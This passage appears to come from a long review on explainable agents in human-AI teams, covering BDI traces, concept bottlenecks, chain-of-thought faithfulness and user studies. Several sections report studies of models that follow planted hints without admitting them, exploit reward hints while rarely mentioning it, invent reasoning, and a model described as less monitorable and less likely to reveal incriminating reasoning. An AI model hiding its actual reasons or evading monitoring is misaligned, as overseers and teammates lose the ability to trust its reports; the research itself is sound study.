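| Distance | The agent has walked a set number of squares since its last message | "I'm going to pick up a dish" |
| Subtask change | The manager has switched to a new subtask | "Now I'll pick up an onion" |

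After each message, the agent stayed silent for at least six seconds. Such messages are status explanations, because they tell the person what the agent is doing now but not why the manager chose it.

The 38 participants each played four rounds of 80 seconds. The researchers assigned them at random to play without explanations, read the messages in a bar at the bottom of the screen, or hear the same messages from a synthetic voice. After the last round, participants rated the agent on 13 scales, including one for how strong a working bond they felt with it.

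| | No explanations | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Average improvement per round | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Together, the two groups with explanations averaged 114 points, 11 fewer than the group without them. The difference, about half the value of one soup, was not statistically significant (p = 0.136).

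With so few participants, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in score only if the difference was at least 0.86 standard deviations. The observed difference was about 0.5 standard deviations. A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4, so explanations may have lowered the teams' scores by more than the value of one soup, or raised them slightly. Fernandes and Sardinha call the work exploratory for this reason. Most participants were also experienced gamers, who may have worked out a good strategy without help.

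The groups with explanations improved about twice as fast, although this difference was not significant either (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent. But these groups also seem to have started lower. Projections from their averages and rates of improvement put them about 18 points behind the group without explanations at the start and about 4 points behind at the end. The messages may have distracted people at first, in which case part of the improvement was only recovery from that distraction.

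The result for the bond is stronger, since it remained significant after a correction for testing 13 scales (p = 0.003). People who heard the messages felt a weaker bond than people who read them or received none, and those last two groups did not differ significantly. Speech did not make the game feel significantly more demanding than text did, so extra mental effort is an unlikely cause.

### Announcing what the agent may not do

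Fernandes and Sardinha attribute the weaker bond to the manager, which chooses a subtask afresh at every time step, without a plan or any record of what the agent has just announced. "I'll place the onion in the pot" describes the manager's choice at that moment, but a person who hears it will take it as a commitment. If the manager then picks a different subtask, the agent seems to have broken that commitment.

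The manager can switch away from an announced subtask while the message is still on the screen. The game ran at ten steps per second, and a text message stayed visible for four seconds, or 40 steps. If the manager had only a 1 per cent chance of changing its choice at each step, the chance that it kept to the announced subtask for all 40 steps would be 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent.

The rule about subtask changes should have let the agent announce its new choice, but the agent had to stay silent for six seconds after each message so that players did not receive too many. If it dropped a subtask one second after announcing it, the agent could not correct the now-false message for at least another five seconds.

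A participant whose agent was silent throughout wrote, "I think we became friends". One participant in the text group noticed that, in the last two rounds, the agent repeatedly announced one task and then did another. Others in that group overlooked the messages until late in the session, which may explain why text did less harm.

These comments fit the researchers' account but do not prove it. Only ten people heard the speech, and the quality of the synthetic voice depended on their browser and operating system. An unpleasant voice could also have weakened the bond. A better test would give every participant the same voice and vary only how long the manager sticks to its choices.

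Fernandes and Sardinha recommend a manager that commits to a subtask for longer than one step, which would bring it closer to a BDI agent, whose intentions persist. But Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues let the manager choose at every step because it then needed less experience to learn and performed better overall, so longer commitments may lose these benefits. A smaller change would be to announce a subtask only after the manager has chosen it for several steps in a row, and to allow corrections at any time. The messages would come slightly later, but the medic would less often set off to meet an engineer that had already switched to another subtask.

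### Policies that decide through concepts

A concept-bottleneck policy puts the named quantities between perception and decision. One part of the network turns the observation s into a list of concept values c(s), and another part chooses the action from that list alone:

action = f(c(s))

The engineer's list might contain 0.97 for "rubble in this room" and 0.92 for "east room unexplored". To explain the step east, a program could change one value at a time and report which ones would have led to a different action. The medic could also correct the engineer again. If she had already searched the east room, the program could set "east room unexplored" to 0, and the network would choose its next action from the corrected list.

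*Prism* (2026) reports that such a narrow channel caused no measurable loss of performance in an agent that plays the board game Go. The agent won every game against the program GnuGo in the baseline test. The researchers then replaced its moves with random legal ones whenever a particular concept was active. For one concept, active in 15.4 per cent of positions, this reduced the win rate to 51.8 per cent. For 60 of the 64 concepts tested, the win rate fell by less than 5 percentage points.

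The test shows that the moves made under that one concept, labelled C16 in the results, mattered a great deal, but it does not show what the concept meant. As with McDermott's "G0034", the agent depends on the concept, but a teammate learns nothing from its name.

Named concepts can reduce performance more severely. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the number and accuracy of the concepts in a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. When there were too few concepts, or the network predicted them too inaccurately, the policies failed to train. Correcting the concept values while the agent was running improved its performance, which is encouraging for the medic. The results were noisy, but they suggest that the effect of a bottleneck on performance depends mainly on whether the list of concepts covers what the task requires and whether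 the network can recognise those concepts.

Even a well-chosen name may not describe all the information in its value. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a component can predict a concept correctly and still encode other information. Suppose the value for "rubble in this room" is 0.99 in dark rooms and 0.91 in lit ones. Both values correctly indicate rubble, but the part that chooses the action could learn to go east at 0.99 and clear the pile at 0.91. The explanation "because there is rubble" would then omit the darkness, which determined the choice. If the medic confirmed rubble in a lit room and the program set the value to 1, the engineer might go east instead of clearing the pile.

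Rounding every value to yes or no would remove this signal. Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty during training that pushes each component to keep only the information relevant to its concept. Their argument is about concept-bottleneck models in general, not agents. But *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that uses concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning, also raises the possibility that leaked information could make the bottleneck pointless. It identifies studies with people as the most pressing need, because it is not yet clear how useful these bottlenecks are in practice.

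The vocabulary also becomes harder to revise. If the concept classifiers were added to a finished agent, developers can add a word the medic asks for by training one more classifier. A concept-bottleneck policy bases its decisions on the list of concepts, so to add a missing concept such as "sagging ceiling", developers have to retrain at least the part that chooses the actions. The medic then has to get used to an engineer that may behave differently.

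## Language-model agents that explain themselves

Unlike a concept-bottleneck policy, which can give reasons only from a list its developers chose before training, an agent built on a large language model has no such list. Suppose one of these models controls the engineer. At each step, a program describes the scene to the model in text, and the model writes some reasoning followed by an action, for example: "I want to explore every room before I clear rubble. The east room is unexplored, so I will go there next. Action: go east."

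The medic can understand this without a surrogate tree or a set of concept classifiers. If she asks about the sagging ceiling, the model can answer even though nobody defined "sagging ceiling" as a concept in advance. The text appears to supply a belief, a goal and a plan in words she uses herself, which would be four of the five inputs that a trained network does not automatically provide. The fifth is a trace that causes the action, and the text may not be one. A language model is a neural network that learned to write sentences like these from text that people wrote, and it could produce them even if they played no part in causing the move east.

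### Reasoning, accounts and reports

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes each token from everything before it, including what it has just written. Reasoning that comes before the action is therefore part of the input from which the model computes the action, and may influence it. An explanation that comes after the action cannot have done so. The medic may hear three kinds of statement from such an engineer:

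| Statement | Example | When it is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning before the action, or "chain of thought" | "The east room is unexplored, so I will go there next." | The action depends on these steps |
| After-the-fact account | "I went east because I explore first." | It names what produced the earlier action |
| Introspective report | "I am still undecided about the rubble." | It depends on the internal state that it describes |

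The human teammate will mostly hear explanations produced after the action, since she asks once the engineer has turned away from the rubble. If the model's written reasoning is still in its input, the model can summarise it, but the summary will be no more faithful than the reasoning was. If the model wrote nothing before choosing the action, it must produce the explanation another way, and the easiest is to write what a person would probably have said.

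### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where exactly this seems to have happened. The researchers traced the internal features (recurring patterns of activation that respond to something recognisable) that led the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to its answer when it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two paths running in parallel:

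1. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, which comes out near 92.
2. The other path works out only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The model combines the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the usual school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn mental arithmetic directly, without such a guide. These would be separate skills, so the model's explanation need not match how it calculates.

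Other models also seem to add in ways no pupil would describe. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. They propose that the models add two numbers by rotating positions on the helix, much as one adds hours on a clock face.

Nobody could have caught the false account by reading it, because carrying the 1 also gives 95. The wrong reason fitted the result, as it did when the surrogate tree explained every move towards a dark room as exploration.

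The same research found that one model can write both faithful and invented reasoning in the same style. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, its activations contained the intermediate step described in its text. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. Telling faithful from invented reasoning by examining activations took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of a few dozen words, and the method captured only part of the computation.

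### The hint test

A cheaper test needs no access to the model's activations:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted one.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They planted cues, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers, and the models followed the cues without mentioning them (recounted in Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026). In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six types of hint on reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per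 cent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint, although their answers demonstrably followed one.

Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and size made little difference. The type of hint mattered a great deal:

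| What the hint claimed | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model itself gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The two lowest rates are a problem for teams, because teammates influence one another in these ways all the time. An engineer that goes east because the commander likes the idea, or because it said earlier that it would, is more likely to leave out that reason than an engineer that found the answer in a file is to leave out the file.

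The 35.5 per cent may be too low, because a model can also switch to the hinted answer by chance, and leaving the hint out of its reasoning would then be correct. Reordering the options so that the target came first produced such a switch in 186 of 5,976 runs, so chance switches were probably no more common than that. The claim about an earlier conversation produced only 650 switches, and if 186 of those happened by chance, the true rate would be about 50 per cent.

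Results for the same model also vary widely between versions of the test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time. In Young's test the figure was 74.8 per cent with one judging method and 94.8 per cent with another. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, and the provider may have updated the model between the two tests. A figure of 39 or 75 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hint and the judge's criteria. Comparing models within one test is safer. In Chua and Evans's test, a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the cue only 7 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

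The medic would probably not read the reasoning anyway, since it can run to thousands of tokens and she has a few seconds. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers for words related to the hint, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but 28.6 per cent of the answers. For one model the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but the answers may just have been too short to mention the hint, since the prompt asked only for a choice between four options. Either way, a developer who wants the engineer to give its actual reasons can't assume that its message to the medic will include what was in its reasoning.

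*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary benchmark questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. If the engineer answered yes to both "Is the east room nearer than the north room?" and "Is the north room nearer than the east room?", at least one of its arguments would have to be a rationalisation. Reasoning models again did better than others, but were still not entirely faithful.

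### Leaving out and making up

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. An explanation can omit a cause without being false, and a network's computation involves too many simultaneous influences for any readable text to list them all.

On three small models, the hint test classed at least 80 per cent of the reasoning as unfaithful. Other tests were then applied to the same cases. One replaces all the written reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the reasoning was contributing to the answer, whether or not it mentioned the hint. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of the supposedly unfaithful cases passed this test, and in one setting 60 per cent did. A statistical analysis also showed that part of a hint's effect can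 pass through reasoning that never mentions it. For example, the commander's remark might lead the engineer's model to write a paragraph about how promising the east wing looks, and that paragraph might then lead to the move. The paragraph would be a cause of the move even though it omits the remark.

Zaman and Srivastava also had each model answer the same question many times. If a model leaves out the hint only because it has to be selective, some of its answers should mention it. For the hint about the professor, one model had an almost 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but the other two stayed below 50 per cent. For two less conspicuous types of hint, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

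These results do rescue some of the written reasoning from the charge of being mere decoration. They are less comforting for a teammate, who hears one explanation and not sixteen. If every attempt has the same chance p of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

which reaches 90 per cent when p is only about 13 per cent. And an incomplete explanation can mislead the medic as badly as a false one if the missing factor is the one that changes. When the commander starts to favour the west wing, the engineer may turn round, and nothing in its paragraph about the east wing would have prepared her for that.

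### Can a model report its own internal states?

Researchers could worry less about omissions if a model could inspect its own activations and report what it found. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether any model can do this by inserting a state whose content he already knew. He recorded a model's activations for a concept, subtracted those for a control prompt, and added the difference to the model's activations while it answered a question about whether it noticed an injected "thought".

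When a concept was injected into their activations at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20 per cent of the time. They did so before the concept had affected anything they wrote, so they could not have inferred it from their own text. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets this condition, is accurate, and is caused by the state it describes. He also requires that the model represent the fact that it is in that state, but has only indirect evidence of this. He calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the models may have invented details they added about their experience.

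Another of his experiments tests after-the-fact accounts more directly. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. So its account of an earlier output drew on its earlier internal state, not only on the text. Injecting a concept could also make such an account wrong, since the model claimed an intention it had never formed by itself.

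*Latent Introspection* (2026) found a much fainter effect in another model. When the model was simply asked about an injection, its probability of answering "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. The difference was easier to see in the middle layers of the network. A medic who asked this model would almost always hear "no", even when the network contained some information about an injection.

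Fluent self-description alone does not count as introspection under any of the definitions discussed here. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, do not count a model's description of its own creative process as introspection. They accept, as a minimal case, a model that correctly works out its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words.

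### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which goes some way to explaining why reports are right in some cases and wrong in others. They looked for the part of a model's activations that it is ready to put into words. Let h be the activations at one layer, and let J be the average effect that a small change in them has on the final layer, for the present token and later ones. The researchers estimated J from a thousand prompts. Then

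scores = W · norm(J h)

gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, where norm rescales the values and W is the model's own final step from activations to tokens. The tokens with the highest scores form a list of what the model is disposed to mention, now or later.

These lists often contained steps that the model never wrote down. For "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such replacements produced the expected new answer 54 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the model. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 came to the top of the list in the order the calculation requires. If that model had explained that it added 4 and 17, doubled the result and then added 7, the explanation would have been right, unlike the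 one about carrying the 1.

But this part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the typical variation in the activations for a concept. In an experiment where the model thought of an item and then named it, swapping in another item's version of this part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the other 93 per cent or so had that effect in only 5 per cent. Anthropic reports that when the researchers blocked this part entirely, the model still held a normal conversation but lost its more advanced abilities.

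An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that what a language model reports can depend on a separate representation from the one that guides its behaviour. They gave a model a passage with line breaks at a regular width and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines at about the right place, but no number appeared in the lists, and changing any width in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the breaks. When they asked for the width instead, numbers did appear and the model answered 46. The same change now made it answer 65. The model used the width in both tasks, but the researchers could change its report without changing its line breaks.

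The engineer might keep close to the wall in the same automatic way. If the medic asks why, her question may cause the network to assemble an answer in its reportable part through a process that had no role in where the engineer walked, even if the answer is correct. An account of a deliberate choice that took several steps is more likely to be faithful. The method is still approximate, and it can only find concepts that correspond to a single token.

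In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) apply a similar technique at every token of the written reasoning. They train a classifier on the results to detect unfaithful reasoning and show where it diverges from the model's computation. Such a classifier could one day check the engineer's message before the medic receives it. She needs this check because participants in Zhang and colleagues' study could not reliably spot such errors themselves.

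### How far to rely on written reasoning

The best argument for trusting written reasoning is that a language model needs it to solve hard enough tasks. An ordinary model passes its activations through a fixed number of layers for each token, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something. For a longer calculation, it must write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, so someone who reads it learns something about how the model reached its answer. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers were among those who argued in 2025 that written reasoning was a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

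The argument weakens as the task gets easier. The sum with 21, 42 and 49 took three successive steps, and the model completed them without writing any down. Choosing whether to explore or clear the rubble is probably no harder. A model may need written reasoning to plan a search of the whole building but not to choose the next room, which is what the medic usually asks about. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that is consistent with this. Probes on a model's activations before it had written any reasoning predicted whether it would use a hint, and they were as accurate as another language model that read the full reasoning. The reasoning may still have affected the outcome, but the outcome was already fairly predictable before the reasoning began.

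Training can make a model's explanations less faithful to the computation behind its answers. If developers reward only correct answers, a model can earn the reward whether or not its stated reasoning is honest. In Young's account of the 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit planted hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Rewarding text that people like may also make explanations less faithful. Chua and Evans found evidence that reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, have this effect.

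A network's design also affects how much of its reasoning people can read. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in its model GPT-6 Astra had alarmed several AI safety experts. A looped network passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps before writing anything. The experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

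OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that readers are less able to detect misbehaviour from its written reasoning. Astra has more control over the content of its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", and The Stack quotes it as saying that the decrease holds across most output lengths.

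These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and says it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. Readable reasoning is still one of OpenAI's core research goals, but the company concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model that do not depend on readable reasoning.

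A fall in monitorability weakens one of the medic's grounds for believing the reasons Astra gives her for going east. It does not show that those reasons would be worse, since she isn't trying to catch a saboteur. Written reasoning is good evidence when a model cannot avoid revealing how it reached its answer. The more control a model has over that text, the more its explanations depend on what training rewarded it for writing.

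### Joining a language model to a BDI program

A BDI agent doesn't need a hint test, because its trace records the steps that led to the action. Developers can keep this advantage by using a BDI program to make decisions and the language model to handle language. Faithful CoT, a 2023 method by Lyu and colleagues that Young describes, takes a similar approach to answering questions. A language model translates the question into a short program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The explanation is faithful by construction, but the method works only for questions that can be written as programs.

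How much a BDI structure guarantees depends on which jobs the developers give to the language model:

| What the language model does | What the record establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the BDI program's trace into words | The goals and beliefs behind the action | Whether the sentence matches the trace |
| Turns messages and scenes into beliefs | Which beliefs led to the action | Why the model wrote those beliefs |
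| Proposes plans that the BDI program stores and carries out | Which plan the engineer is following | Why the model proposed that plan |
| Reads lists of beliefs and goals, then chooses the action itself | What was on the lists | Whether the choice depended on them |

The last arrangement is the easiest to build, and on the screen it looks just like a BDI agent. It is also the least dependable, because the lists are only more text in the model's input and may not affect its action. A developer can delete an entry and run the model again to see whether the action changes, but has to repeat this check in many situations, whereas a rule in a BDI program always fires only when its condition holds.

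If the program stored the plan, the engineer would keep to it even if the language model proposed a different one at every step. This would also help with the broken announcements that troubled players in the cooking game.

Suppose the language model only translates. The medic says over the radio, "East room's done, and watch the ceiling in the hall," and the model turns this into `explored(east)` and `unsafe(hall)`. The first entry stops the rule that was sending the engineer agent east, so the agent turns round, and the trace shows the medic the true reason. The second entry has no effect unless a programmer wrote a plan that mentions unsafe ceilings. Without such a plan, the agent walks through the hall and can explain faithfully which rule sent it there. A language model that made the decision itself might well have avoided the hall. It would have given the ceiling as its reason, but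 the medic could not have checked whether that was the true reason.

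## Experiments on explanation and team performance

An engineer's explanation can be true and still not help the medic reach more victims, because she has to notice the message, understand it and act differently as a result, while doing her own work. Researchers have therefore measured whether people like and trust an agent that explains itself, whether they can predict what it will do, and whether the team gets a better result.

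A BDI agent is a useful baseline because explanations taken from its trace are already faithful. If those explanations don't help a team, making explanations of neural networks more faithful won't be enough to help one.

### A symbolic agent as the baseline

Harbers and colleagues tested their block-fetching agent with 16 people, who each worked with it twice. The person and the agent searched rooms and delivered six coloured blocks in a fixed order, as fast as they could. They could not see each other, and only one could be in a room at a time, so they could easily search the same room twice or go after the same block.

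In both sessions the agent reported what it saw and what it was doing, and in one it also gave the goal of each action. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding reasons to the agent's messages, not the effect of communication itself.

| | With goals | Without goals |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 596 seconds | 593 seconds |
| Had a good idea of what the agent was doing (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.1 |
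| Understood the reasons for its behaviour (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Thought the team was effective (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Found the amount of information just right | 15 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

Among the ratings, only the difference in the second row was statistically significant (p = 0.030). People's sense of understanding the agent's reasons barely changed, even though the agent had added those reasons.

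Explanations read directly from an agent's goals did not speed up this team, but the times varied so much that the experiment can't rule out an effect of a minute in either direction. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval, which treats the two sets of times as independent, runs from about 70 seconds faster to about 75 seconds slower.

A gain on one measure can easily fail to produce a gain on the next. Knowing what a teammate is doing saves time only if it changes what a person does. Suppose the medic learns that the engineer will explore the east room. If the only victim she can reach is to the west, she will go west with or without the message, and she loses a second or two reading it. Liking an explanation is even less closely tied to performance, because people can like a false one, as some participants in the study of decision paths did.

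### Liking and trust

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven types of explanation with no explanation. The 286 participants read short stories and answered 14 multiple-choice questions about them, with advice from a virtual robot. The researchers wrote every explanation by hand and tested them in advance, so that no type would do badly just because a program had generated it poorly. The robot gave wrong advice on five questions, and its explanations for those questions supported the wrong answers.

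Afterwards, participants filled in a 30-item questionnaire about how well the robot had explained itself. Silva and colleagues compared these ratings with other results:

| Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 0.56 |
| The robot's perceived social competence | 0.43 |
| Number of correct answers | 0.15 |

The last correlation is statistically significant but weak. Squaring it shows that the ratings account for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy (strictly, in their rank order), compared with about 31 per cent for trust. No type of explanation made people significantly more accurate, faster or more trusting than any other type, or than no explanation, and no type changed how often they accepted wrong advice.

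Participants rated only counterfactuals as significantly more explanatory than no explanation. These describe how the story would have to change for the second most likely answer to be right. Participants rated bare probabilities as the least explanatory type, which is discouraging for confidence figures like the one in PeCoX, though PeCoX also supplies a contrast. However, the participants were judging advice, and the robot took no actions for them to coordinate with.

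The task in *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2023) is much closer to the medic's. Sixty people each worked with an agent called RescueBot and had eight minutes to carry victims to safety in a simulated disaster area. A critically injured victim was worth 6 points and a mildly injured one 3. Whenever RescueBot found a victim or an obstacle, it suggested what to do and gave some of its reasoning, such as its confidence or the features that counted most.

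For one group, RescueBot varied the amount of reasoning at random. For the other three, it adjusted the amount to an estimate of the person's trust, workload or performance. Verhagen and colleagues report these significant differences from the first group:

| What RescueBot adapted to | Difference from random variation |
|---|---|
| Trust | Higher trust |
| Workload | Higher trust (3.77 against 3.43) |
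| Performance | Higher satisfaction with explanations (4.23 against 3.74), but a lower score (19.2 against 25.0) |

The agent that adapted to performance gave more reasoning to people who were doing badly. Verhagen and colleagues think these people fell further behind because they had more to read. People who worked with this agent were more satisfied with its explanations than people whose explanations varied at random, but they scored almost 6 points less, about the points for one critically injured victim.

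Trust rose in two groups and the score fell in a third, so the experiment does not show that trust itself harmed performance. It also does not show that explaining was worse than giving no explanation, because every group received explanations of some kind. With three groups compared on five measures, one of these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Predicting the agent and building the house

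Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, ran two experiments that examine prediction separately from performance. In both, a person and an agent worked together on a house with 89 parts in the video game Minecraft. The agent could fetch materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build the house.

The researchers wrote the agent's policy by hand as two small decision trees. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the agent's next job. Each had four leaves, so reaching a decision took no more than two questions. Participants could always see the game from the agent's point of view. In addition, they saw one of three displays:

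- nothing more
- a status explanation, taken from the trees' current output
- the trees themselves, with the active branch highlighted

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted the game to test their situational awareness, a term from human-factors research for how well a person grasps what is going on. The questions covered three levels:

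| Level | What the questions covered | Status explanation | Displayed tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the person and the agent are doing now | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Comprehension | What the agent can do and what it takes into account | Better than nothing | Better than nothing |
| Projection | What the agent will do next, or would do if something changed | No significant gain | Better than nothing |

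A tree shows the conditions for every possible job, while a status explanation covers only the present one, so it makes sense that the tree helped people predict what would happen if something changed. The result agrees with the finding that decision paths helped people predict an agent's next move, and in both cases the participants only watched.

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience each built the house alone, then built it three times with the agent, using each display once in random order. The researchers told them they were working with three different agents, although the program was always the same. For half the participants, the displays also showed what the agent inferred about them.

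The solo building times fell into two clusters, so Paleja and colleagues called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. The two groups responded differently:

- Novices finished sooner with the status explanation than with no explanation. The displayed tree gave them no significant advantage over no explanation, and they were slower with it than with the status explanation.
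- Experts took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the agent's inferences about them.

Both groups nevertheless rated the agent with the displayed tree as more intelligent than the unexplained agent, and as a better teammate. The display was also the one that most helped observers predict the agent, but it did not make novices faster and probably slowed experts down. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a helpful agent, so the display just gave them one more thing to look at.

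The evidence for this account is weaker than the neat pattern suggests. The researchers divided people into experts and novices only after seeing their building times, the groups were small, and the result for experts was barely statistically significant. The agent was also symbolic, and its trees were far smaller than those extracted from trained networks. Explanations of a network are unlikely to be simpler or more faithful than these, which still slowed some people down.

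### Showing a trained agent's next moves

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, did improve a team's results with information about an opaque agent. They left the agent's network alone and trained a second network to predict its actions:

1. They recorded the agent playing the cooking game Overcooked with a copy of itself and with other agents of varying skill.
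2. They trained the predictor on these recordings. From the last ten steps of a game, it predicts the agent's next three actions.
3. While a person played with the agent, the game drew the predicted actions as arrows and icons on the map.

To keep training simple, the predictor treats each of the three actions separately. Training maximises

log F₁(y₁) + log F₂(y₂) + log F₃(y₃)

where Fᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the predictor gave to yᵢ, the action that the agent really took at step i. This ignores the links between actions. If the agent is equally likely to go "left, up" or "up, left", the predictor gives each direction a probability of 0.5 at both steps, and may display "up, up", which the agent would never do.

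Wang and colleagues divided 87 people into groups that saw these predictions, random predictions or none. Everyone played ten 80-second rounds across five kitchens with two agents, one trained only with itself and the other with a range of partners.

The predictions significantly raised scores in four of the five kitchens. Random predictions did not help, so people weren't just benefiting from having something extra on the screen. The fifth kitchen had an obvious division of labour, with one player filling the pots and the other serving. The players' paths hardly crossed, and the three groups scored about the same.

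The predictor got 60 to 87 per cent of individual actions right when the agent played with people, depending on the agent and the kitchen. In seven of the ten combinations of agent and kitchen, it was less accurate with human partners than with artificial ones, probably because people did things that were not in the recordings.

People who saw the predictions felt better able to tell what the agent intended, but they weren't significantly more satisfied with it as a teammate. This is the reverse of what happened with the displayed tree in Minecraft, where the agent's ratings rose and performance did not. (The tests on these ratings count each person several times, so they make the evidence look stronger than it is.)

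The result may not carry over to the medic's question. The game ran at five steps a second, so three actions covered only 0.6 seconds. That can be enough to avoid a collision in a narrow kitchen, but the medic would learn no more about the engineer's purpose from an arrow pointing east than from watching the engineer step east. Wang and colleagues leave the player to infer the agent's goal, and suggest that future work show the goal directly. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, messages that named the agent's subtask in the same game did not significantly raise scores.

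### Plans, priorities and moral decisions

Displays that look further ahead can even make people perform worse. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, by Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, reports an experiment in which 180 people defended cities in a game by shooting down missiles, some of which were no threat. Each person played unaided, with an aiming agent that made the right decision 80 per cent of the time, with a visual display, and with both the agent and the display. Each group of 30 used a different one of six displays, which were designed to show what the agent was doing, why, or what would come next.

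The table covers the sessions with a display but no aiming agent. It compares the share of threatening missiles that people hit with their share when they played alone:

| Display | Question it was meant to answer | Change in share hit | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes that mark threats | What | −1 point | 3.25 |
| Numbers that rank targets | What | +4 points | 3.72 |
| Larger squares for greater threats | Why | +7 points | 4.27 |
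| Paths of the missiles | Why | +3 points | 4.75 |
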